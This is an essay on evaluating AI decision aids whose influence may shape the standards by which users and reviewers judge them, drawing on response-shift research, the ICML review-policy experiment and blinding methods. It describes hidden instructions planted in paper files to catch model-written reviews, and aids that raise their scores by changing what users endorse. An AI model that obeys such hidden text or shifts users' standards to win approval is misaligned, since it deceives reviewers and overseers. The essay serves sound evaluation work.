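# Independent Reviewers as a Check on AI Aids That Everyone Uses

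## How an AI aid can shape the standard by which it is judged

Many people now talk through hard decisions with an AI system before making them. An evaluator could ask these people whether the system improves their thinking, but it may also have changed what they count as good thinking, so their approval may be partly a result of its influence. To address this, evaluators can bring in outside reviewers who took no part in the work and have no stake in the result. This helps if the reviewers' standards were not shaped by the system too, but that is harder to assume as more people use AI.

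Suppose 200 people each have to decide whether to move an ageing parent in with them, pay for help at home, or look for a residential home. An evaluator picks 100 of them at random to work with an AI aid, and then all 200 write a page giving their decision and reasons. The other 100 are "unaided" only for this task and may use AI every day for other things. Some weeks later, each person rates their own reasoning from 0 to 10. The aided group averages 7.5 and the unaided group 6.5, and the aided people add that they thought better than they would have alone.

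A rating compares a piece of work with a standard, and the aid had an hour to influence both, so the one-point gap may not show how much the aid improved the work. Say the aid kept asking for more options, set them side by side, and praised the user for weighing everyone's interests. The user then writes a page that lists many options and weighs everyone's interests, and comes away believing, perhaps without ever putting it into words, that a well-reasoned decision looks like this. Weeks later, the user judges the page by that idea and finds that it fits, since both came out of the same conversation. It would fit just as well if the page were no better than what the user would have written alone, or worse, for instance because it treats a mother's plain wish to stay in her own street as one interest among six.

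This is self-ratification: an aid changes a person's standards, and the person then uses the changed standards to approve of the aid's effect.

The rating is weak evidence that the aid improved reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that aided people would report better reasoning with probability 0.9 if the aid had really improved it, and with probability 0.8 if the aid had only changed their standard. The report then multiplies the odds of a real improvement by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so an evaluator who started at even odds ends at about 53%. Recruiting more people would not help much, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of an average that both explanations predict.

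### Response shift

This problem predates AI. In 1979 George Howard and colleagues studied a training programme that aimed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than before it, yet said in interviews that it had done them good. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021), Howard's group suspected that the participants' internal standard of dogmatism had changed, and coined the term "response shift" for this.

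Howard (1980) concluded in *Response-Shift Bias* that even a true experiment can give invalid results if the intervention changes the standard by which participants rate themselves. This is the conclusion that matters most for the 200 carers, because random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start but cannot keep them on the same scale afterwards. Only one group gets the aid, so any change of scale that the aid causes becomes part of the measured difference between the groups.

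A small case from Vanier and colleagues shows the arithmetic. Someone with chronic back pain rates it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Then comes an attack of renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, and the patient learns what worse pain is like. The same back pain now gets a 3. The rating fell by two points and the pain did not fall at all. Response shift, on their definition, is present whenever the change in the thing itself does not fully explain the change in the scores. In the simplest form:

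observed change = real change + shift, or here −2 = 0 + (−2).

For the carers, the one-point gap is likewise a difference in reasoning plus a difference in standards. It could be 1 + 0, 0 + 1 or 2 − 1, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. The last is plausible, because an aid that shows people what thorough reasoning looks like may make them harder on themselves, much as the training programme seems to have done with dogmatism. So response shift can make an aid look worse as well as better, and self-ratification is the case in which it makes the aid look better.

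Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, extended the idea to include changes in a patient's values and in what the patient understands by quality of life. The back-pain case is an example of recalibration, in which the points on the scale come to mean something else. In reprioritization, the components of what is being judged change in importance. After the aid has brought up burnout several times, a daughter may give more weight to her own exhaustion and less to a promise she once made her father. In reconceptualization, the definition of what is being judged changes, as when "reasoning well" used to include sitting down with her father and asking him, and now means a complete table of options. Reprioritization and reconceptualization look more dangerous for self-ratification than recalibration does, because they change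 which features of a page count in its favor, and the aid is likely to have put those features there.

In health research, such shifts are usually modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies that tested 4,868 separate effects. Only 793 of the effects (16.3%) showed response shift. This percentage is more informative than the number of studies that detected response shift (130), because each study tested about 32 effects on average, and with so many tests at least one will often show a shift by chance. Most median recalibration effects lay between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and the medians for reprioritization and reconceptualization rarely passed 0.15.

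If the carers' ratings had a standard deviation of two points, a recalibration of that size would come to 0.4 to 0.6 of a point, which is a good part of the gap but not all of it. It is doubtful that the sizes found in the review apply to the carers. The review covers patients' reports in studies published before 2021, and most of those patients had lived through an illness or a treatment. An AI aid discusses with its users what a good decision involves, so larger shifts would not be surprising.

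Howard's remedy was to ask people, after the intervention, to rate again how they had been before it. This "then-test" is meant to make both ratings rest on the same standard. But it depends on memory, and Vanier and colleagues describe how people who expect to have gained a skill, but have not, may remember their earlier selves as worse than they were. *The inclusion of then-test questions in post-test questionnaires* (2012) reports that adding them changed the answers to the ordinary questions. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) examined 11 methods, including the then-test, in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* and found none that was best overall.

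The then-test has a deeper problem when it is used to judge an AI aid. It applies the later standard to both the earlier and the later decisions, and that standard is the one in doubt. A carer who uses the aid and looks back at a decision made without it last year will mark that decision down for lacking whatever the aid has since taught people to look for, which will make the improvement look bigger.

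### A source that vouches for itself

Philosophers call the underlying pattern epistemic circularity, in which someone defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from the same source. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, starts from a belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To find out whether the senses are reliable, one could collect many such beliefs and count how many were true. But the obvious way to check each one is to look, which relies on the senses again. Defending the premises therefore requires assuming that the senses are reliable, even though the argument avoids crude circularity by not including that claim as a premise. Alston also considers sending another person to the window, but says this "hardly changes the logic of the situation".

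The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells a case of Jonathan Vogel's that is closer to the carers' situation. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she does not know it is accurate. When the gauge reads full, she believes both that it reads full and that the tank is full, and she notes that the two agree. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She happens to be right, but she would have compiled the same perfect record if the gauge had been stuck on full.

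When a carer rereads a page made with the help of an AI aid, they credit the aid for each option they think was worth listing and each worry they think was worth weighing. But the standard they use to decide what was worth including may have come from the aid.

Alston holds that such arguments can give a person a justified belief, provided that the source is in fact reliable. But he later pointed out that the same is true of crystal-ball gazing, because if it were reliable, its record could be used to show that. The argument therefore does not separate the sources that deserve trust from those that do not. The carers' ratings seem to have the same problem. The aided people may be right that they reasoned better, but the users of a bad aid might make the same claim.

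This circularity is easier to escape in their case than in the goldfinch's. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to rely on that source, and he thinks sense perception is plausibly basic. An AI aid isn't, because people judged decisions about their parents long before AI aids existed, just as Roxanne can check the tank with a dipstick. The evaluator needs someone who still judges by other means. If everyone available had learned to judge from the same aid, it would in practice become something like a basic source, and asking another person would change little, as in the goldfinch case.

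Remark 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* describes a man who is unsure when his train leaves and consults his mental picture of the timetable. Wittgenstein argues that justification means appealing to something independent, and that a mental picture nobody can test isn't independent. He compares consulting it to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its reports are true. The copies all come from one press, so their agreement adds no evidence. If a hundred carers who have used an AI aid all approve of it, their agreement is better evidence than that, because each has a different parent and had a different conversation with the aid. But it is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who had never used the aid.

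### Tools that aim at later approval

This matters because some designers propose to measure an AI aid by people's later approval. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (January 2026), a rough research note, describes five tools to help people make decisions they would endorse. One, "reflection scaffolding", is a patient coach that asks questions, pushes back, and helps users decide in ways they will endorse later. Another, the "guardian angel", watches a person's mail and documents and steps in before they do something they would regret; it "optimizes for endorsement later, not momentary impulse". A third, a recommender system, learns partly from how worthwhile people found an item a few days afterwards. To help such tools outdo ordinary chatbots, the note suggests judging their impact after careful reflection instead of by immediate feedback.

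Judging an AI aid by whether users endorse its help later, after careful reflection, is clearly better than counting clicks, because the delay gives impulses time to pass. But a delay does not restore a standard that has shifted, especially if the user keeps consulting the aid in the meantime. A system that learns to raise later endorsement can do so by helping people make better decisions or by changing what they endorse, and either one raises its score. If people use a reflection tool for the careful reflection itself, the tool is again influencing the standard by which it is judged.

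Forethought warns of related dangers, including similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. It acknowledges that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, and that users may find it hard to say afterwards which content was useful to them. The tools are sketches, and nothing in them rules out an outside check.

### Two outside checks and what can spoil them

The more familiar check is to give the pages to outside reviewers without telling them which came from people who used the aid. In the carers' case, the reviewers might be social workers or people who have looked after a parent themselves. They were not in the conversation, so it cannot have changed their standards, and they have no decision of their own to feel good about. If they also prefer the aided pages, the evaluator has evidence the carers' own ratings could not provide.

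In cross-judging, the carers themselves are the judges, and the aided and unaided groups each judge pages from both groups. Suppose the aided judges rate the aided pages two points higher than the unaided pages, and the unaided judges rate them half a point higher. The difference of a point and a half is the own-side preference, and it suggests that the two groups judge by different standards. It does not show which group's standard is better, and a changed standard may well be an improvement.

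Both checks depend on someone whose judgement the aid has not influenced. If a retired social worker reads the 200 pages and prefers the aided ones, those pages may be better. But her taste may also resemble the aid's, which could happen in different ways.

A reviewer judging a care plan may paste it into a chatbot and ask for an assessment. This is live use, in which a reviewer consults AI while reviewing. Or she may use no AI that day, but have read so many AI-drafted care plans over the years that she now expects parallel options and a tidy list of next steps, and marks down plans that lack them. This expectation is an absorbed standard, a criterion of good work that a reviewer took over from AI systems and applies even when no AI is present. Taking away her phone would stop live use, but she would still apply the absorbed standard.

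Alternatively, she may have learned to look for parallel options as a student, decades ago, and the aid may favour them because its training data included the writing of people like her. In such cases of common inheritance, people and models resemble each other because the models learned from people. Developers may sometimes arrange this on purpose. Forethought, for example, suggests collecting data on how professionals think through each step of a coaching conversation and fine-tuning models on it. A social worker who then approved of the model's advice would be recognising her own profession's habits. The aid would not have corrupted her judgement, but if the profession has a blind spot, she and the aid may share it, and her approval would not reveal it.

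A larger panel can dilute one reviewer's bias. Shared contamination is more serious. It occurs when most available reviewers favour what the aid produces, either because they use the aid while reviewing or because they have absorbed its standards. Adding more reviewers from the same pool does not correct this bias. Common inheritance does not count as contamination, although the two can look alike.

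As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI systems. The forum post *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* says that millions of people turn to language models for advice every day, and that they are all consulting the same few models. It argues that users inherit a model's moral commitments without having chosen them. That would be absorption on a very large scale, but the post makes its case by analogy with a television series and does not measure it. People can also use AI without absorbing its standards, since someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe need not pick up a view about how to reason. With this many users, it has become hard to find reviewers who have had no contact with AI, but the number of users is not evidence of how many now judge by its standards.

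The same uncertainty applies to the 100 unaided carers. If they have already picked up the aid's standards in ordinary life, they will judge much as the aided carers do, and cross-judging will show little preference in either group for its own side, however far both groups' standards have shifted.

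## Choosing reviewers and keeping AI out of the review

An evaluator who has collected 200 carers' pages first has to decide who will read them. Lay readers, such as people who have looked after a parent, can say whether a page makes sense to them and whether it takes the parent's wishes seriously. They may not know, as a social worker would, whether the home help it describes exists locally or whether someone with moderate dementia could live safely with it. But social workers share a training, and may have learned from it to value things in a care plan that matter little to the family. Neither group can tell from the page how the decision will turn out.

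The evaluator also has to decide how familiar with AI the reviewers should be. People who rarely use AI have had fewer chances to absorb its standards, and they can still be found. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the share who ever use one at about half, up from a third in 2024. The other half probably differ from users in age and in their attitude to technology, so a panel of non-users may have its own biases. Heavy users resemble the people the aid will serve, but they are also the most likely to consult a chatbot during the review, and they may recognise aided work by its style. Recruiting some of each and recording how much each reviewer uses AI takes little effort and lets the evaluator compare the two groups' verdicts.

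### When two panels disagree

The choice of reviewers can reverse the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three AI models the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages per author. Readers saw one human and one AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. The readers were 28 people with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies paid study participants.

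The MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human prose (odds ratio 0.13), while the general readers preferred the AI prose (odds ratio 1.82). These ratios make the preferences look larger than they were, because each divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins. If the AI passage wins with probability p, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². Solving for p gives about 27% for the MFA-trained readers and 57% for the general readers. The MFA-trained readers also favoured the human writers on how well they captured the author's style, while the general readers split almost evenly.

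Combining the two groups would have hidden this disagreement. Three MFA-trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair, so averaging all 22 votes would show a preference for the AI passage about 53% of the time. An evaluator who published only that figure would report a slight preference for AI prose, even though the trained readers rejected it nearly three times in four.

The researchers then further trained (fine-tuned) one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both panels now preferred the AI's passages. The MFA-trained readers chose them in 58% of the comparisons on quality and 74% of those on style, and the general readers in 70% and 80%. The MFA-trained readers' earlier verdict on prose from prompted models therefore did not carry over to a fine-tuned one. A verdict on an AI aid may similarly stop applying when the developer updates the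 aid.

The experts agreed with each other more than the general readers did, but this does not show that their judgments were right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.41 for quality under simple prompting, against 0.08 for the general readers. Agreement shows that people share a standard, and they could share it because they see real faults or because they went to similar schools. The experts also marked down the passages that an AI-text detector rated most machine-like, which the general readers hardly did. Clichés accounted for part of this effect, and marking down a cliché is fair. Some of the rest may have been dislike of a style they recognised.

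The MFA-trained readers were not quite outside reviewers, either. They had written the human passages, and although none judged their own, they were choosing between a colleague's passage and a machine's. They later preferred the fine-tuned model, so loyalty alone is unlikely to explain their earlier choices.

The evaluator should decide which panel counts, based on the claim being tested, before seeing any ratings, and should report the panels separately. Lay readers are better judges of whether families find the aided pages more helpful, while social workers are better judges of whether the aided plans are safer. Expert time is expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid the MFA-trained readers $75 for ten quality comparisons and the general readers about $15 an hour.

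### A randomised ban on AI in reviewing

Whoever the evaluator chooses for the panel may use AI during the review, and the obvious remedy is to ban it. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tested such a ban at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where 17,886 reviewers handled 24,661 submitted papers.

The conference had two policies. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spell checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work, and to polish their own text. It barred reviewers from asking a model to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or outline or write the review.

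Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. The organisers randomly assigned a tenth (1,686) of the remaining 16,877 papers to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. Only reviewers bound by the ban read the first group. Papers in the second group could have reviewers under either policy, which weakens the comparison between the groups.

A second randomisation dealt with that problem. About half of the reviewers had said they would accept either policy. Among those whose papers all allowed the permissive policy, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Because 940 papers had at least one review from each group, the researchers could compare the two groups' reviews of the same paper.

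| Measure | Ban | Permissive policy | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Randomised papers |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | Randomised papers |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | Randomised papers |
| Mean review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | Randomised papers |
| Human-written reviews, by detector estimate | 52.2% | 37.0% | Samples from all papers under each policy |
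| Human-written reviews, by detector estimate | 48.2% | 35.4% | Samples from randomised reviewers |
| Reviewers who admitted using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% | Survey volunteers |

The policy made almost no difference to the verdicts. Acceptance rates differed by half a percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly two points. Within the 940 papers, reviewers under the permissive policy gave scores 0.002 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Their reviews were slightly longer. The area chairs, who supervise reviewers, rated the reviews of papers under the permissive policy slightly higher, but adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage, and there was none in the within-paper comparison.

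The rates of admitted use are less reliable than the rest. They come from a voluntary, anonymous survey two months after the review period, which drew 1,486 responses from nearly 20,000 reviewers and chairs. The organisers excluded people they had already caught breaking the ban, and reviewers with the conference's top award made up 41% of the reviewers who answered, against 25% of all reviewers. Reweighting for awards raises the 22.5% only to 23.3%, but it can't account for rule-breakers who chose not to reply. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of respondents admitted at least one use that even that policy forbade.

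### From the effect of the rule to the effect of AI use

If nobody had obeyed the ban, it would have had no effect on scores, even if consulting a chatbot moved every score by a full point. So the near-zero result says something about AI use only to the extent that the ban changed it. Suppose that the policy affected scores only by changing who used AI, and that nobody used AI because of the ban. Then:

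effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ difference in use between the groups.

The difference in AI use was 91.5 − 22.5 = 69 percentage points according to the survey. Dividing the within-paper result by 0.69 gives an effect of 0.003 points, with an interval from about −0.10 to 0.10, which would be negligible on a six-point scale. According to the detector, the randomised groups differed by 48.2 − 35.4 = 12.8 percentage points. Dividing by 0.128 instead gives an effect of 0.016 points, with an interval from about −0.52 to 0.55. Half a point is a large effect, since the standard deviation of papers' mean scores was a little over 0.7.

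The real difference in AI use probably lies between the two estimates. The survey's 69 points is likely too high, because its figure for the ban includes reviewers who had asked to work under it, and they presumably obeyed it more than the randomised reviewers did. The detector's 12.8 points may be too low, since it looks only at the text and would class a review as human-written if a model had explained the paper and the reviewer had then typed every word. If the real difference was 40 points, the interval would run to about 0.17 in each direction. All three intervals are somewhat too narrow because they don't account for uncertainty in the difference in use.

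The calculation also covers only reviewers whose use of AI depended on the policy. Some reviewers would have used AI under either policy, and the experiment cannot show how it affected their scores. These may well be the reviewers who rely on it most. The permissive policy allowed help with reading and polishing, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who let a model decide whether the work is good.

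A more basic difficulty for someone evaluating an AI aid is that the experiment measured the average effect over all papers, AI-assisted or not. If live use raised the scores of AI-assisted papers by 0.2 and lowered the others by 0.2, and the two kinds were equally common, the average effect would be zero. The carers' evaluator needs to know whether live use widens the score gap between aided and unaided pages. That requires randomising reviewers' access to AI and comparing the gap in the two groups.

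We also cannot tell from the ICML result whether both groups had already absorbed standards from AI. A reviewer's score can be treated as the sum of the paper's quality, a tilt from absorbed standards, and any effect of using AI during the review. Random assignment spreads the tilt evenly over the two groups, and a ban that lasts one review season does not remove it, so the tilt cancels when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. If every reviewer had learned to add 0.4 points for chatbot-style exposition, the difference between the groups would still have been close to zero. Detecting the tilt requires a separate test of the reviewers' standards.

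### How often paid participants use AI

Most evaluators won't have access to a conference's reviewers and will hire people online. Estimates of how many of these people use AI vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025 and recorded copying and pasting. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Each platform had only about 50 participants, so the 8% represents four people, but the difference is far too big to be chance.

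The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026), which matched ChatGPT histories donated by workers with 712,930 of their submissions on a high-quality platform. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it appeared in only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. The 1% figure could be an underestimate, because workers who donate their histories may have less to hide than others, and ChatGPT logs do not record the use of other chatbots.

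A study by Prolific staff and outside academics looked for surveys that software had completed. The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, and a critic pointed out that outsiders cannot check the tool. The lead author suspects that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because chatbots did much better on the same questions.

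At the other extreme, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of the Prolific participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This figure is best treated as an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy text for other reasons. Researchers' impressions are not much help. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online reported seeing AI-generated ones, but only five of the 44 had used a detector.

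These figures partly measure different things. Guntuku's 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of which may have asked for little writing, and reviewers who have to explain a judgement in prose have more reason to open a chatbot. Still, the choice of platform seems to matter a great deal. Suppose reviewers who consult a chatbot favour aided pages by two points more than they would on their own. The panel's average preference then shifts by 0.02 points if 1% of reviewers consult one, by 0.16 at 8%, and by almost 1.7 at 83.7%, which could easily account for the whole result.

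Guntuku also found that 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. An evaluator should therefore limit how many pages any one person reviews, so that a single heavy user cannot supply a large part of the ratings.

### Enforcing the rule

The easiest measure is to ask reviewers to pledge not to use AI. Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants to agree to this and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked. A difference that small could be due to chance. ICML reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban, but more than a fifth of those who answered the survey admitted breaking it. Many who admitted inappropriate or borderline use blamed their workload or unclear rules, so a short task and a list of examples may work better than a sterner warning.

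A pledge can also stop software that fills in surveys for people. When Xu and Malkin tested three such agents in February 2026, two never completed the version that asked for answers without AI, and the third completed it in 7 of 30 runs. However, Rilla and colleagues note that repeated warnings can make participants suspicious and self-conscious. A reviewer who has just read a warning about AI may start guessing which pages came from AI.

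Text detectors are cheap to run, but they can wrongly accuse reviewers who used AI only to polish their own writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews, some human and some wholly or partly AI-written. The two commercial detectors caught 98.3% and 95.8% of the fully AI-generated reviews, and wrongly flagged none and 1% of the purely human ones. But they labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished human reviews as AI-written. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations if every reviewer had used AI only for polishing. A total ban avoids these false accusations because polishing then breaks the rule too, but the detector will miss many of the polished reviews.

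A low error rate can still produce many false flags when few people cheat. Prolific checks open-ended answers for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs. Its *Authenticity checks* reports that this check wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine participants, and that 98.7% of its flags in testing were correct. If only 1% of a panel used AI, a check with the same false-flag rate that caught all of them would still flag about six honest people for every ten AI users, so only 63% of its flags would be correct. It makes more sense to rerun the analysis without the flagged reviews than to accuse anyone.

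Text detectors also can't help when a reviewer asks a chatbot for a verdict and enters only a number, because there is no text to check. In Guntuku's data, half of the assisted submissions involved bounded answers like this. Chakrabarty and colleagues required two or three sentences of explanation for every choice, screened the explanations with a detector, and dropped readers who had used AI to write them. This catches readers who have AI do the whole task, but not those who take a chatbot's verdict and explain it in their own words.

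According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), ICML's organisers hid instructions for language models in each paper's file, where a person would not see them. The instructions were to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A review with both phrases almost certainly came from a model. The organisers put the chance of even one false flag among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. They flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among them.

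This method falsely accuses almost nobody, but it misses most AI use. Under the permissive policy, where 91.5% of surveyed reviewers said they used AI, it flagged only about 2.9% of reviews. It mainly catches people who upload the file and paste back the output, and reviewers who know about the trick can easily avoid it. It can also mislead honest reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer for another conference, NeurIPS, who found hidden instructions after converting a file to another format. He assumed the authors had planted them and at first rejected the paper.

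Blocking copy and paste is a cruder option. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, while 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions.

Supervised sessions, in which reviewers work in a room without devices or give their verdicts aloud on a video call, give the strongest assurance that reviewers aren't using AI. Rilla and colleagues rate live sessions as the highest level of verification available. Supervision also takes a lot of staff time and raises privacy concerns. If five people each read all 200 carers' pages, at six minutes a page, one-to-one supervision would take 100 hours.

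An evaluator who cannot supervise every review could supervise a random fifth of them, which would take 20 hours. If the aided pages have about the same lead in the supervised reviews as in the rest, reviewers' live use of AI probably does not explain the lead. If the lead is clearly smaller under supervision, the evaluator should base the verdict on the supervised reviews, even though there are fewer of them. With only a fifth of the reviews supervised, a modest difference between the two leads would be hard to tell from chance.

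## Hiding from reviewers who had the aid

A reviewer who never uses a chatbot may still score a page higher or lower because she knows its writer used one. Some people distrust anything written with AI, and others expect it to be better. Blinding guards against both biases by hiding which pages came from the aided group.

### Preparing the pages

Before anyone reads a page, the evaluator should write down what the reviewers will rate, such as whether the plan respects the parent's wishes and whether this family could carry it out. An evaluator who chooses the criteria after seeing the pages may unintentionally favour those on which the aided pages do well. It is also better to draft the criteria without AI, because a chatbot may suggest the same features that the aid encouraged in its users' pages. Reviewers who followed their instructions would then be applying the aid's standard.

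An assistant then removes names, dates and file details from all 200 pages, puts them in the same plain type, and cuts remarks like "the chatbot asked me what Dad would want". Each page gets a random code, and someone who has no contact with the reviewers keeps the list that links codes to groups. Each reviewer sees the pages in a different random order, because people tire and a plain page looks worse right after a polished one. If reviewers compare pages in pairs, the aided page should be on the left in half of the pairs.

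The evaluator also has to decide what to tell the reviewers. Reviewers who hear nothing about AI are less likely to look for it, though the evaluator should explain afterwards. The evaluator could instead measure the effect of suspicion. In an experiment listed in Peer Review Congress' *Organizers and Advisory Board*, 73 people rated the quality of peer reviews, some of which involved AI, and the researchers told only half the raters that AI might be involved. If the carers' evaluator also told only half the reviewers, and the aided pages led by a similar amount in both groups, suspicion would probably not be affecting the comparison much.

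Once all the ratings are in, the reviewers go back to a sample of pages and guess whether each writer had the aid. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for signs of AI while rating. This check is easy to leave out, and according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most clinical trials never measure how well their blinding worked.

### Measuring whether the blinding worked

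Medical researchers often summarise such guesses with Bang's blinding index, which they calculate separately for each group:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know".

An index of 0 is what guessing at random would produce. It is 1 if every guess is right and −1 if every guess is wrong. Suppose five reviewers each guess about 20 aided and 20 unaided pages, which gives 100 answers per group:

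| Pages | "Aided" | "Unaided" | "Don't know" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aided | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0.35 |
| Unaided | 28 | 52 | 20 | 0.24 |

For the aided pages, the reviewers did as well as if they had recognised 35, guessed on another 50 and got half of those right, and given up on 15. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.52 for the aided pages and from 0.07 to 0.41 for the unaided ones. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats 100 answers from five people as if each came from a different person.

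Researchers disagree about how high the index can go before blinding has failed. *Probiotic supplementation for anxiety symptoms in people with Parkinson's disease* counts values between −0.2 and 0.2 as success, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* accepts values up to 0.30. The blinding failed for both groups of pages by the first rule, but only for the aided pages by the second.

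The evaluator should always look at both groups' indices together. Reviewers who suspect AI everywhere might call 70% of the pages in each group aided. The index would then be 0.40 for aided pages and −0.40 for unaided ones, although the reviewers could not tell them apart. *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz* reports a similar pattern. The participants' index was 0.46 in the group with real stimulation and −0.44 in the group with sham stimulation, because people in both groups tended to think theirs was real. The index for the person assessing them was 0.48 in the real group and 0.46 in the sham group, so the assessor could often tell who had received which. The real group's indices, 0.46 and 0.48, would not have shown this difference on their own.

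Reviewers can also guess correctly without recognising AI. If they assume that the best pages were aided, and the aid does improve pages, they will be right more often than chance. It therefore helps to ask for a reason with each guess, as *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* did. A reason such as "it ends with a tidy summary" suggests that the reviewer recognised a style, while "it thought of everything" suggests that she was guessing from quality.

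An evaluator who finds a high index is safer keeping all the pages and checking whether reviewers who guessed well gave the aided pages a different lead from reviewers who guessed at random. Rerunning the comparison on only the pages that reviewers guessed wrongly would make the aid look worse than it is if reviewers take good pages for aided ones, because those pages would be the weakest of the aided pages and the strongest of the unaided ones.

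### What blinded readers can add

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared people's approval of AI-assisted writing with how blinded strangers perceived it. They gave 1,501 UK adults three political proposals each. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly.

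The writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63.0% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience is unlikely to be the reason for the preference, since they had already written a paragraph themselves. An evaluator who looked only at these results would conclude that the AI helps people say what they think.

The researchers then showed the paragraphs to 10,017 other people, without saying who had written them or mentioning AI. About ten readers rated each paragraph on 29 questions about the text and its writer. The main analysis left out the 15.7% of cases in which writers had preferred their own version, so it covers only AI text the writers were content with. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than their own versions did. Readers also found the AI versions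 23.4 points more informative, and the odds that they placed a writer in a higher education category were about five times as great with the AI version.

Röttger and colleagues compared the readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions. This tested whether the AI versions were more faithful, since people might sound milder than they are when they write alone. AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate. So strangers got a less accurate picture of the writers from the kind of paragraph that many writers had approved because it expressed their opinion better.

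This result depends less on the readers' taste than a verdict on quality would, because readers can judge how extreme someone sounds without a view about what good writing is. The carers' evaluator could do something similar by asking each carer, before the aid is introduced, how sure they are about what to do, and later asking reviewers how sure the writer of each page seems. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether the aided pages make hesitant people look certain.

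The writers did not want all of these changes. The researchers asked how far they would accept AI having various effects on their writing, on a scale where 50 is neutral:

| Effect of the AI version | Change in readers' ratings | Writers' acceptance (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Writer seems more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

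The writers may not have noticed that the AI made them sound more extreme. The researchers tested this with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI version and again before choosing between the two versions. Some warnings mentioned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited or preferred the AI text. A general warning leaves writers to find the exaggeration in their own paragraphs, which may be hard to do alone.

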